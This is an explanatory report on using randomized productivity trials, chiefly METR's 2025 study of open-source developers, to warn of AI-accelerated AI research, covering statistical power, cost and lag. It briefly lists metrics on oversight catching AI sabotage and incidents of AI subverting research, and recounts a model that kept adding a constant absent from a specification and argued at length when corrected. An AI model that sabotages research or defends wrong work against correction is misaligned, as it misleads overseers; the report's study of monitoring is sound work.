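# Randomized productivity trials as warning signals of faster AI research: cost, statistical power and lag

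## What a productivity trial measures and what it is meant to warn of

A randomized productivity trial randomly assigns people to work with or without AI, or randomly selects which pieces of work they do with it. Some trials compare a newer AI model with an older one instead. The experimenters then compare how long the work took, or how much of it people finished. Most trials are meant to find out whether a tool helps its users. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, gave its own trial of software developers a further purpose, listing it under "Early warning for AI R&D acceleration" in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). AI research acceleration here means faster AI research and development that results from using AI in that work.

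A warning would be useful because AI companies could speed up their research a great deal before anyone outside them notices. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants disagreed widely about how likely a runaway acceleration is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and that preparation should start now. As AI systems do more of the research, human researchers see and understand less of it, and faster progress leaves everyone less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. Much of this could happen in secret, because companies often use new models internally before releasing them.

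METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a small pilot survey from August 2025, measured the disagreement. Eight specialists in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting events in general, estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they were asked to assume that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the two medians were close, at 20.5% and 18%.

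*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) provides a more direct estimate, for which Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3x to 3x, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026) reports these figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A warning in late 2026 would therefore mostly concern how large the acceleration is and whether it is still growing. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

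Trials appeal partly because outsiders can run them without a company's permission, and partly because the cheaper kinds of evidence have known faults. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI models, tend to use self-contained tasks that a program can score. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) note that counts of finished work can mislead because AI may write longer code that does the same job, or lead people to split one change into several. People's own impressions can also be wrong. The developers in that paper's trial took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had saved them 20%. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, in part because people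 find such questions hard to answer accurately.

### A trial in miniature

In a hypothetical trial, a programmer lists eight bugs to fix, then tosses a coin for each one to decide whether she may use AI on it. The tosses allow AI for four bugs, which take her 1, 2, 2 and 3 hours, an average of 2 hours. The four without AI take 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours, an average of 2.5.

The bugs she fixed without AI are the control group, used to measure how long such work takes without it. The coin tosses are the randomization. If she had sorted the bugs herself, she might have used AI for the easy ones, and the comparison would have measured the effect of her sorting as well as the effect of the tool. Because the coin tosses don't depend on difficulty, the two groups come out about equally hard over a large number of bugs. She also wrote the list before tossing the coin, so using AI could not change what counted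 as a task.

But eight bugs are too few for random assignment to even out the groups. Suppose AI makes no difference, so each bug takes the same time either way. There are 70 ways to assign four of the eight bugs to the AI group, and in 27 of them that group still finishes at least half an hour faster on average. Chance alone would therefore produce an apparent saving of 20% or more almost two times in five.

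A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the usual 95% intervals would contain the true value. For these eight bugs, a standard calculation on the logarithms of the times gives an interval for the time with AI that runs from about a third to slightly more than double the time without it, which rules out very little. Researchers call an effect statistically significant when the interval excludes "no change".

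Statistical power is the probability that a trial finds a statistically significant effect when an effect of a stated size exists. If AI truly saved the programmer 20%, and her bugs varied as much as these do, a trial with eight bugs would have less than a 10% chance of detecting the saving. She would need about 180 bugs for a power of 80%, the conventional target. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a trial with a given number of bugs would detect with that power. A trial with low power is a poor warning signal because it will usually find no significant effect whether or not AI is speeding up the work.

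### Percentages, time ratios and speedups

Researchers report results in several forms, and it is easy to confuse them. Becker and colleagues use the percentage change in time, which they define as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI not allowed}} - 1$$

The fraction in this formula is the time ratio, which equals 1 + S. The speedup is its inverse, 1 / (1 + S), written as a multiple. If a task takes 19% longer, the time ratio is 1.19 and the speedup is 1 / 1.19, or 0.84x, so the developer works at 84% of the former speed.

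| Change in time | Time ratio | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | 1.19 | 0.84x |
| 4% shorter | 0.96 | 1.04x |
| 18% shorter | 0.82 | 1.22x |
| 45% shorter | 0.55 | 1.8x |
| 50% shorter | 0.50 | 2x |
| 90% shorter | 0.10 | 10x |

Several of these rows come from trials. In an update on its developer experiments, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers returning from the first trial and 4% less among new recruits, though it thought both figures probably understated the benefit. The 45% row matches METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot in which people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. That 1.8x speedup is relative to working with an older AI model, not to working without AI.

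Each end of a confidence interval converts in the same way, but the lower time ratio becomes the higher speedup. The interval around the 18% figure ran from 38% shorter to 9% longer, which is a time ratio of 0.62 to 1.09, or a speedup of 1.61x to 0.92x. The interval includes 1, which means no change on both scales.

A "speedup" given as a percentage is ambiguous. Halving the time is a 50% reduction in time but a 100% increase in speed, and an author may call either one a speedup. Becker and colleagues concede in a footnote that their use of the word is "a mild abuse of language", since speed is a rate and they report changes in time. Percentage reductions in time also make large speedups look closer together than they are. Going from 10% shorter to 20% shorter raises the speedup only from 1.11x to 1.25x, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it, from 5x to 10x. The multiple is therefore better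 for tracking a rise over several years, though a speedup on tasks is not yet a speedup of research as a whole.

### What a warning signal has to do

A productivity trial measures uplift, the amount by which AI raises a person's productivity, at one date. METR called its 2025 result a snapshot of that period's AI in one particular setting. A warning signal has to detect a change in uplift, which takes at least two measurements of similar people doing similar tasks. Both measurements have errors, so if two separate estimates are equally precise, the interval around their difference is about 1.4 times as wide as the interval around either. A trial can therefore be large enough to show that AI helps but too small to show that it helps more than it did a year earlier.

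Keeping the two measurements comparable is probably the harder part. METR started a second trial in August 2025 to follow the effect over time, but in February 2026 it judged the data an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. Comparing a newer model with an older one in a single trial measures the change directly, but does not show how much the older model was already helping.

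The signal also has to arrive before the decision it should inform, and some of these decisions already have triggers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) collect examples from company policies in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Anthropic's threshold refers to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year, and OpenAI's to a model worth as much as giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Governments might adopt their own triggers. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* includes a proposal to name the automated research activities that carry severe risks, set thresholds for them, and give companies reasons to move resources elsewhere once they exceed a threshold.

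An assessment can easily come too late for such a decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5, and it assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15, almost four months earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review took documents and data as its evidence and, unlike a trial, had no participants to recruit. Models also keep improving in the meantime. Two weeks after the review, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

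Finally, the signal has to be hard to distort, whether deliberately or by accident. Once a number can trigger new obligations, people have a reason to influence it. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate how much of their research AI does, for fear of government intervention. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 survey of the field, notes that much of the evidence comes from researchers at leading laboratories who have reasons to emphasize AI's contribution. Benchmark problems can also leak into the data on which developers train a model. Raising the score in a trial on people's real work is harder, since the obvious way to do it is to make the model more useful to them. This resistance to optimization does not protect against a biased sample, as the refusals in METR's second trial showed.

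### Trials among fourteen proposed metrics

Trials are one of many ways to track the automation of AI research. Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose fourteen metrics for tracking this automation and its effects, and rate how feasible each would be. They recommend using several together because none tracks automation perfectly.

| Feasibility | Metrics |
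|---|---|
| High | AI performance on research benchmarks; tests for misaligned behavior; staff surveys on AI use and productivity; computing costs as a share of research spending |
| Moderate to high | Gains in computing efficiency; number of researchers and spread of their performance; division of computing power among activities; lists of actions that AI may take without approval |
| Moderate | Trials comparing humans, AI, and humans with AI; software that tracks how researchers spend their time |
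| Low to moderate | Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; later checks for defects in AI-generated work; incidents of AI subverting research |

Eight of the fourteen rank above trials. The trial Chan and colleagues have in mind compares people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI under rules fixed beforehand, all on AI research tasks. The organizers have to recruit expensive participants with the right expertise, design the rules of collaboration, and run the groups on matching tasks. If someone has already measured human experts on the same tasks, adding a comparison with AI alone costs very little. For companies that want to know whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, the paper recommends benchmarks and staff surveys as the most straightforward tools and says trials need "significantly more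 effort".

Chan and colleagues say that many of their metrics lag, recording automation only after it has happened. But they classify trials, along with benchmarks, as leading indicators of whether AI could take over research work. Trials also cover people and AI working together, which benchmarks of AI alone do not.

The limitations they list are still serious for a warning signal. A trial on benchmark-style tasks shares the faults of benchmarks. The tasks leave out much of what makes research difficult, such as unclear goals and slow feedback, and the results depend on the technical set-up. Trials on developers' own work, like that of Becker and colleagues, largely avoid the problem of artificial tasks, but their tasks differ from one trial to the next. The gap between working with and without AI also varies with the participants' skill and the choice of tasks, since open-ended problems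 favor collaboration and well-defined ones favor AI on its own.

The most important limitation here is that results are hard to compare over time. An evaluator can rerun an old AI model on the same problems and expect much the same score. People perform less consistently, and a new trial usually has new participants with different skills, which may explain a difference between this year's result and last year's. Chan and colleagues advise researchers to state the participants' skill level and to cover diverse kinds of task. Stating the skill level costs almost nothing, but covering more kinds of task means paying for more hours of expert work.

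## Running a trial on developers' own tasks: METR's experiment of early 2025

METR's first productivity trial ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues published the results in July 2025. The tools are long out of date, but METR kept most of the procedure for its second trial.

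### From recruitment to finished work

Several earlier experiments had set programmers artificial exercises. In one, developers built a basic web server, and the experimenters reported a 56% speedup. Becker and colleagues doubted that such results carried over to real work, partly because the models had probably seen many similar exercises in training. METR instead recruited existing contributors to large open-source projects, where developers often work through shared lists of bugs and requested features.

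METR found the developers through staff contacts, programming forums and the profiles of active contributors on GitHub, the main site for hosting open-source projects. Fifty-one people filled in a first survey, and METR narrowed them down to about twenty, several of whom dropped out early. METR also discarded the work of three developers, two because their projects had paused and one for widespread cheating. The remaining projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and included scikit-learn and Hugging Face's Transformers, both widely used in machine learning. METR wanted experts because earlier studies had mostly found larger gains for less experienced workers and had seldom looked at people this skilled. That choice made the sample narrow, and METR did not draw it at random from any wider population.

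METR paid developers by the hour because a bonus for each finished task would have rewarded them for splitting up their work or lowering their standards. It also taught each developer the basics of Cursor on a half-hour call, to avoid measuring the time people take to learn the interface. Before the trial, 93% of the developers had used AI chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor.

Each developer then listed real work that their project needed, split where possible into tasks of two hours or less. They finished their lists before the tasks were randomized. The tasks were ordinary work, though developers said they were at the small end of their usual range. The lists left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs, which take up part of a maintainer's time.

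Before each task was assigned, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without. The forecast without AI gave METR a measure of difficulty that the assignment could not influence, and the difference between the two forecasts showed how much the developer expected AI to change the time. The forecasts were fairly good measures of difficulty, and their correlation with the actual times was about 0.6.

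METR next simulated a fair coin flip for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. With this task-level randomization, every developer does some tasks with AI allowed and some without, so differences in skill between developers largely cancel out. The flips produced 136 completed tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, a split that chance can easily explain. On the AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any AI tool or none, so the trial measured the effect of having AI available. On the others, they had to avoid all generative AI, including AI autocomplete, but could still use ordinary search engines.

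The results could still have been biased, because developers chose the order of their tasks after seeing which ones allowed AI. A developer who did the AI-free tasks while fresh and the AI tasks while tired would have made working with AI look slower than it was. No developer reported doing this, but METR could not rule it out.

Developers recorded their screens as they worked, and METR had people label 143 hours of the video, noting roughly every ten seconds what the developer was doing. The recordings served partly to check compliance. Developers used AI in 3 of 54 labeled recordings of tasks where it was forbidden, and used none in about 16% of the recordings where it was allowed. Newman (2025) points out in *Not So Fast* that both would shrink any difference between the groups, so neither could produce a slowdown.

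The developers also logged their active working time in two parts, before and after another contributor reviewed the code. Counting the second part avoids crediting a tool with saving time when it produces quick but poor work that needs repair later. Repairs after review averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. To check the logs, METR recalculated the effect from the length of the screen recordings and found a 25% increase in time, compared with 24% from the logs for the same tasks.

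### From working times to an estimate

A plain comparison of averages shows the AI tasks taking 34% longer. Some of that was bad luck in the draw, which had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group: developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for them without AI, against 106 minutes for the control group. Dividing the time ratio of 1.34 by 116/106 brings it down to about 1.22. Becker and colleagues made a more careful version of this correction with a regression, a method for estimating how an outcome varies with several factors at once:

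$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log \widehat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time task *i* took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and $\widehat{T}_i$ is the time forecast for it without AI. $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that made the task quick or slow, and $\beta$ is the effect of AI after allowing for difficulty.

Logarithms suit this kind of data because they turn a percentage change into a fixed amount, so the same $\beta$ can apply to a ten-minute fix and a four-hour feature. They also limit the influence of huge overruns, which are common in programming. In a plain average, a few of these can outweigh dozens of normal tasks. For example, one of the sixteen developers maintains jsdom, a project that recreates much of a web browser in JavaScript. He expected to spend 30 minutes finding out why some tests ran slowly,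 and with AI it took him 4 hours and 7 minutes.

The published result was a 19% increase in time, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. That corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.174, because $e^{0.174} \approx 1.19$. The interval implies a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in $\beta$) of about 0.079, since $0.174 \pm 1.96 \times 0.079$ gives 0.019 and 0.329, which correspond to time ratios of 1.02 and 1.39. Converting $\beta$ to a ratio of average times in this way assumes that AI shifted working times without changing how widely they scattered around the forecasts. If AI had made more tasks finish far ahead of or far behind forecast, the ratio of average times could differ from $e^\beta$.

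Including the forecasts made the estimate much more precise, because they explain much of the variation in how long tasks take. They introduce no bias, since the developers made them before the random assignment. Becker and colleagues also tried the simple ratio and three other regressions, one of which allowed for fixed differences between developers, and all pointed to a slowdown.

The width of the interval depends on whether the 246 tasks are treated as independent, as they are in the main method. Fifteen tasks by one person may provide less information than fifteen tasks by fifteen people, because that person's habits affect them all. Becker and colleagues therefore recalculated the uncertainty with methods that group tasks by developer, and most of these gave similar intervals. The exception was a somewhat wider interval from a bootstrap, which builds thousands of simulated trials by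 drawing developers at random from the sixteen and then drawing tasks from each.

This matters because the original interval only just excludes zero, and one about 12% wider on the logarithmic scale would include it. Becker and colleagues argue that grouping by developer isn't strictly necessary, since METR randomized tasks and did not choose the developers at random. That is reasonable if the question is whether AI slowed these sixteen people. The wider interval is better for judging experienced developers in general, but it accounts only for chance. A second trial with different projects could give a different answer for reasons that no calculation on these 246 tasks would reveal.

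### Why the developers were slower

Neither METR nor the outside experts it consulted expected a slowdown. Becker and colleagues listed 21 possible explanations for it, including flaws in their experiment, and checked each against the recordings, surveys, interviews and subsets of the tasks.

| Evidence | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Supports a role (5) | Over-optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with their projects; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked |
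| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; unrepresentative tasks; AI leading developers to enlarge tasks; the order of tasks; bias in who took part; preferring ease to speed; poor first versions that needed repair; below-average skill with AI; waiting for output; untried ways of getting more from the models |
| Points against a role (6) | An unfamiliar code editor; cheating or too little use of AI; unfinished tasks; the measure of time; the statistical method; outdated models |

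Over-optimism differs from the other factors on this list because it could explain why developers would keep using AI even if it slowed them down. AI was optional, so a developer who noticed it wasting time could have stopped using it, and the effect should then have been no worse than about zero. A real slowdown suggests that developers either didn't notice or had another reason to continue. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

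The other four supported explanations are related. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and it slowed them more on the kinds of task they rated themselves expert in. It was more useful for unfamiliar work, such as using a tool that was new to one developer. The models also struggled with very large codebases and unwritten conventions. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of the developers said they often had to make major changes to its code. In the recordings of AI tasks, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but this saved less time than using AI added.

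The jsdom maintainer, who worked through 19 tasks on weekends in March and April 2025, had a similar experience. When he had the AI write many similar tests, it didn't follow the style of the examples in neighboring folders, so he had to keep checking its work and rewriting his instructions. It was also poor at turning the official specifications for web browsers into code. One model kept adding a constant that the specification did not contain, and generated long justifications when he objected. He found repetitive work more engaging with AI, but didn't think it went any faster. Though he had barely used AI agents before, he doubted that inexperience explained much of his slowdown. He thought that running several agents in parallel would have been more promising than supervising one at a time.

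Some of the unclear explanations for the slowdown are still weaknesses of the trial. Developers knew which tasks allowed AI, since a coding assistant has no placebo, and several said that being in an experiment led them to use it more than was sensible. By Newman's count, developers who said they had used AI as they normally would completed only 70 of the 246 tasks. Developers who were experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible completed the rest. AI slowed the first group less, but did not speed them up. Developers also wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, which might mean their work was more thorough. But the difference was not statistically significant, and developers who said AI had led them to enlarge their tasks were slowed less than the others.

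The evidence on skill shows how much one developer can change a subgroup result. Only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and AI seemed to cut his time by about 25%, which suggested that practice helps. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks moved the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about any such subgroup.

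The slowdown also seemed to conflict with METR's measurements of AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this was about an hour, and many tasks in the trial were about that long. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a test of AI agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but could not be used without changes, because of missing tests, wrong formatting or poor quality. METR (2025) suggested that this partly explains the conflict, because time horizons came from tasks that a program can score, and models may do better on those than on work that has to satisfy a human reviewer.

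Developers completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus and before products that hand whole tasks to an agent were in wide use. Becker and colleagues said that better models might soon speed up developers in the same setting. By February 2026, METR (2026) was reporting that newer models probably did speed developers up materially.

### The gap between belief and measurement

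The trial collected predictions from people with very different kinds of expertise, and all of them were wrong in the same direction.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, beforehand | 39% shorter | 1.64x |
| 54 machine learning experts, beforehand | 38% shorter | 1.61x |
| Developers, before each task | 24% shorter | 1.32x |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% shorter | 1.25x |
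| Measured result | 19% longer | 0.84x |

The developers' misjudgment in the fourth row is striking because they had by then spent weeks working with and without AI and logging their hours. In a post about how it presented the findings, METR (2025) said it considered this misjudgment more robust than the slowdown. The interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero but stays far from what the developers believed. Even if AI had added only 2% to their time, they would have been wrong by 22 percentage points. METR also expected the misjudgment to hold in more settings than the slowdown, which depended on particular tools and projects. It considered giving the slowdown less prominence for these reasons, but decided to state it clearly because it was a real measured effect, and especially because it was in tension with METR's own earlier research.

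The gap became the main argument for trials because the obvious alternative is to ask people. An AI company can survey its staff in an afternoon about whether AI is speeding up its research. In a podcast interview with McKenzie, *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Becker mentioned such surveys specifically and said that people shouldn't put much faith in the numbers they produce. He called self-reports unreliable, but was not sure that an experiment of this size could show them to be systematically too optimistic.

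The developers logged task times that agreed with the recordings, and they had some sense of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast a time saving of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. But they misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed. Judging that required comparing the hours they worked with the hours they would have worked without AI, which could be estimated only from the control group.

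The evidence for the gap is still thin. The developers' estimate after the trial comes from one exit-survey question that sixteen people answered. When METR (2026) reviewed the subject in May 2026, it knew of no other study that had collected survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. The trial shows that experienced professionals can be badly wrong about their own productivity, but one comparison cannot establish how wrong people usually are.

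METR still surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4x and 2x. The median estimate of the gain in value for March 2025, when the trial was under way, was 1.3x. These were different people estimating a different quantity, so the contrast with the trial's 0.84x proves little. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR leaned towards thinking that knowing about the trial had made them more realistic.

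METR still recommends surveys because they are inexpensive, cover many kinds of work and are easy to run inside AI companies. Surveys could even serve as a warning signal if people's errors stayed the same size, because higher estimates would then reflect a larger true effect. But the trial measured that error only once, with early-2025 tools. If people's enthusiasm has since grown faster than the benefit, a survey would show an acceleration that had not happened.

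## Choosing the sample size and paying for it

A trial meant as a warning has to be large enough to detect a rise in uplift, and its organizers usually have to pay for every hour of work in it. METR published the confidence interval, task counts and rate of pay from its first trial, which provide a realistic basis for estimating both the size and the cost.

### How small an effect a trial can detect

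Suppose developers do *N* tasks, half with AI and half without. Let σ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of working time (its typical scatter) after allowing for how long the developers forecast each task would take. The average of *N*/2 independent tasks has a variance of σ²/(*N*/2), and the variance of a difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances. The standard error of AI's effect on log time is therefore

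$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

METR's interval implied a standard error of about 0.079 from 246 tasks, so σ was about 0.079 × √246 / 2, or 0.62. This formula assumes an even split, but the actual split of 136 and 110 tasks makes almost no difference to the result. Since $e^{0.62} \approx 1.86$, a task one standard deviation slower than expected took nearly twice as long as expected. An effect of 10% or 20% is small compared with that variation, which makes it hard to detect.

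An estimate is significant at the usual 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that size, half of all estimates would fall short by chance. For 80% of them to be significant, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is therefore

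$$\mathrm{MDE} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \mathrm{SE} = 2.8 \times \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

For METR's trial this comes to 0.22 on the logarithmic scale, which is a time saving of about 20% or an increase of about 25%. METR found a 19% slowdown, which is smaller than that 25% increase. If AI truly slowed developers by 19%, a trial of this size would have only about a 60% chance of finding a significant effect. It would have about a 93% chance of detecting the 24% saving that the developers had forecast.

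The forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times. If the correlation is the same for the logarithms, adjusting for the forecasts removed about 36% of the variance, and METR would have needed roughly 385 tasks to get the same precision without them. Becker and colleagues also tried to gain precision by assigning tasks in balanced blocks, but stopped after 25 tasks because the developers' lists were too short.

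*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts standards from medicine, economics and other fields, uses a stricter significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims. An estimate then has to lie about 2.81 standard errors from zero, and keeping the same power takes 70% more tasks. METR's slowdown was 2.2 standard errors from zero, so it would not have qualified. The stricter level makes sense for a discovery that other people will build on, but it is harder to justify for a warning, because with a fixed number of tasks it makes a trial more likely to miss a real acceleration.

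### Detecting a change between two trials

Both trials in a comparison contribute error, so for two trials like METR's, the standard error of the change is √2 × 0.079, or 0.112. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.313, and $e^{0.313} \approx 1.37$. The speedup would therefore have to rise by about 37%, for example from 1.5x to 2.05x, for the pair of trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

An early warning should pick up smaller changes than that, since a 10% rise every quarter compounds to 46% in a year. The number of tasks needed to detect a 10% shift comes from setting the minimum detectable change equal to the logarithm of 1.1:

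$$2.8 \times \sqrt{2} \times \frac{2 \times 0.62}{\sqrt{N}} = \ln 1.1 \approx 0.095$$

The solution is roughly 2,650 tasks in each trial, almost eleven times as many as METR had.

| Speedup, or factor by which it shifts | Tasks for one trial to detect the speedup | Tasks in each of two trials to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1,330 | 2,650 |
| 1.25x | 240 | 480 |
| 1.5x | 73 | 147 |
| 2x | 25 | 50 |

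A large second trial cannot make up for a small first one. Even if METR ran a new trial with unlimited tasks, the first trial's standard error of 0.079 would keep the smallest detectable shift between them at about 25%. An organization that wants to track small changes therefore has to pay for a large first trial before it knows whether there will be any acceleration.

The change between METR's two trials was just large enough to be statistically significant, although the second result on its own was not. The time ratio was 1.19 in the first trial and 0.82 among the ten developers who returned for the second. The speedup therefore rose by a factor of 1.45, and combining the two published intervals gives a 95% range of about 1.05 to 2.0 for that factor. This range accounts only for chance. Six of the original sixteen developers are missing from the second figure, and METR thinks that refusals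 to work without AI biased it.

As AI becomes more useful, showing that it helps at all takes fewer tasks and so costs less. In the last row of the table, a single trial needs only about 25 tasks to detect a true 2x speedup, and perhaps two or three more to allow for estimating σ from so few. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a trial in which five participants worked on reproducing the results of 20 research papers. Despite its small size, the trial found a statistically significant time saving.

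Measuring how much AI speeds up the work is still expensive. A 25-task trial that estimated a 2x speedup would have a 95% interval from about 1.2x to 3.3x. That interval rules out no effect, but it includes both a modest speedup and a tripling of speed. A trial this small adds little when most people already accept that AI speeds up the work.

### Several tasks from the same developer

All these figures treat tasks as independent. The usual correction for several tasks by one person multiplies the variance by the design effect:

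$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of tasks per developer, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one developer's tasks are in whatever affects the estimate. It ranges from 0, when a developer's tasks are no more alike than tasks from different developers, to 1, when they all carry the same information. Dividing *N* by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

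METR's developers averaged about 15 tasks each. With a ρ of just 0.02, the design effect would be 1.29, and the 246 tasks would provide as much information as about 190 independent tasks. If the trial is used to judge developers in general, that alone would widen the confidence interval enough to include zero. A ρ of 0.02 is plausible. Under task-level randomization, it would mean that a typical developer's time ratio was within about 19% of the average.

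Developer-level randomization has less power than task-level randomization because ρ then includes lasting differences in speed between developers as well as variation in how much AI helps each of them. Task-level randomization largely cancels out the differences in speed. If a trial instead randomly assigns each developer to a single group, all of a slow developer's tasks end up in that group, and the difference in speed looks like an effect of AI.

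If this raised ρ to 0.1, the design effect would be about 2.4, METR's 246 tasks would provide as much information as about 100 independent tasks, and the smallest detectable time saving would grow from 20% to 29%. More tasks from the same sixteen developers would help little, because they could never provide more information than 16 / 0.1, or 160, independent tasks. Getting past that limit would require recruiting more developers. Good forecasts reduce the problem, because people who know they are slow forecast longer times. Becker and colleagues found that the developer's identity explained very little after they adjusted for the forecasts.

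METR's second trial suggests that the correction matters in practice. METR collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, which should give a standard error of about 0.044 if the tasks were independent and σ was still 0.62. Combining its separate intervals for returning and new developers gives a standard error of about 0.058, equivalent to about 460 independent tasks. Clustering may explain part of the gap, and noisier data may explain the rest, since some developers ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to log the time each task took.

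### Google's trial and others of its size

Google avoided clustering by giving each participant a single task. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which involved 96 of the company's software engineers. Google randomly assigned half of them to work with three AI features: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and one that turns plain-language requests into code. Everyone had the same task, which was to add a service for logging messages to ten unfamiliar files. The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for those without.

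The standard deviation of log time was 0.69, higher than in METR's trial even though every engineer did the same task. Engineers evidently differ in speed about as much as tasks differ in length. The standard error was 2 × 0.69 / √96, or 0.14, and the minimum detectable effect was a time saving of about 33%.

A simple comparison of log times was significant (p = 0.038). After adjusting for seniority, daily hours of coding and experience with AI tools, the researchers estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, which was not significant (the interval ran from 40% shorter to 3% longer). The estimate shrank mainly because, by chance, 44% of the AI group normally coded for five or more hours a day, against 28% of the control group, and people who coded that much were 32% faster. Based on the published figures, this imbalance accounts for about 0.06 on the log scale, nearly all of the gap between the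 unadjusted and adjusted estimates.

Unlike METR's forecasts, these background facts did little to make the estimate more precise. Together they explained only about a tenth of the variation in log time. Asking people how long a particular task will take seems far more informative than asking about their careers.

Paradis and colleagues call their trial at Google adequately powered for its main effect. That holds if the true effect was as large as the 56% found in the earlier web-server experiment, which they cite as one reason to expect a benefit. They also cite a pooled analysis of 4,867 developers that found a 26% increase in output. If the true gain was 26%, the trial had less than a 40% chance of detecting it. The pooled analysis could include so many developers because it counted code submissions made during normal work, but such counts have the faults that METR designed its trial to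 avoid.

Trials with programmers often have about a hundred participants. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and lists 95 freelancers in the web-server experiment, about 100 people at ANZ Bank and 24 in a smaller experiment with three short tasks. Its own experiment had 151 participants, but the randomized phase tested whether code written with AI is easier for other people to modify, and found no significant difference.

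Significant results from trials this small also tend to overstate the effect. With a standard error of 0.14, an estimated time saving has to be at least 24% to be significant. If AI saved 10%, every significant estimate of a saving would be more than twice the true saving. A reader who noticed only the significant results would think AI was far more useful than it was, and might mistake the next, more accurate trial for a decline.

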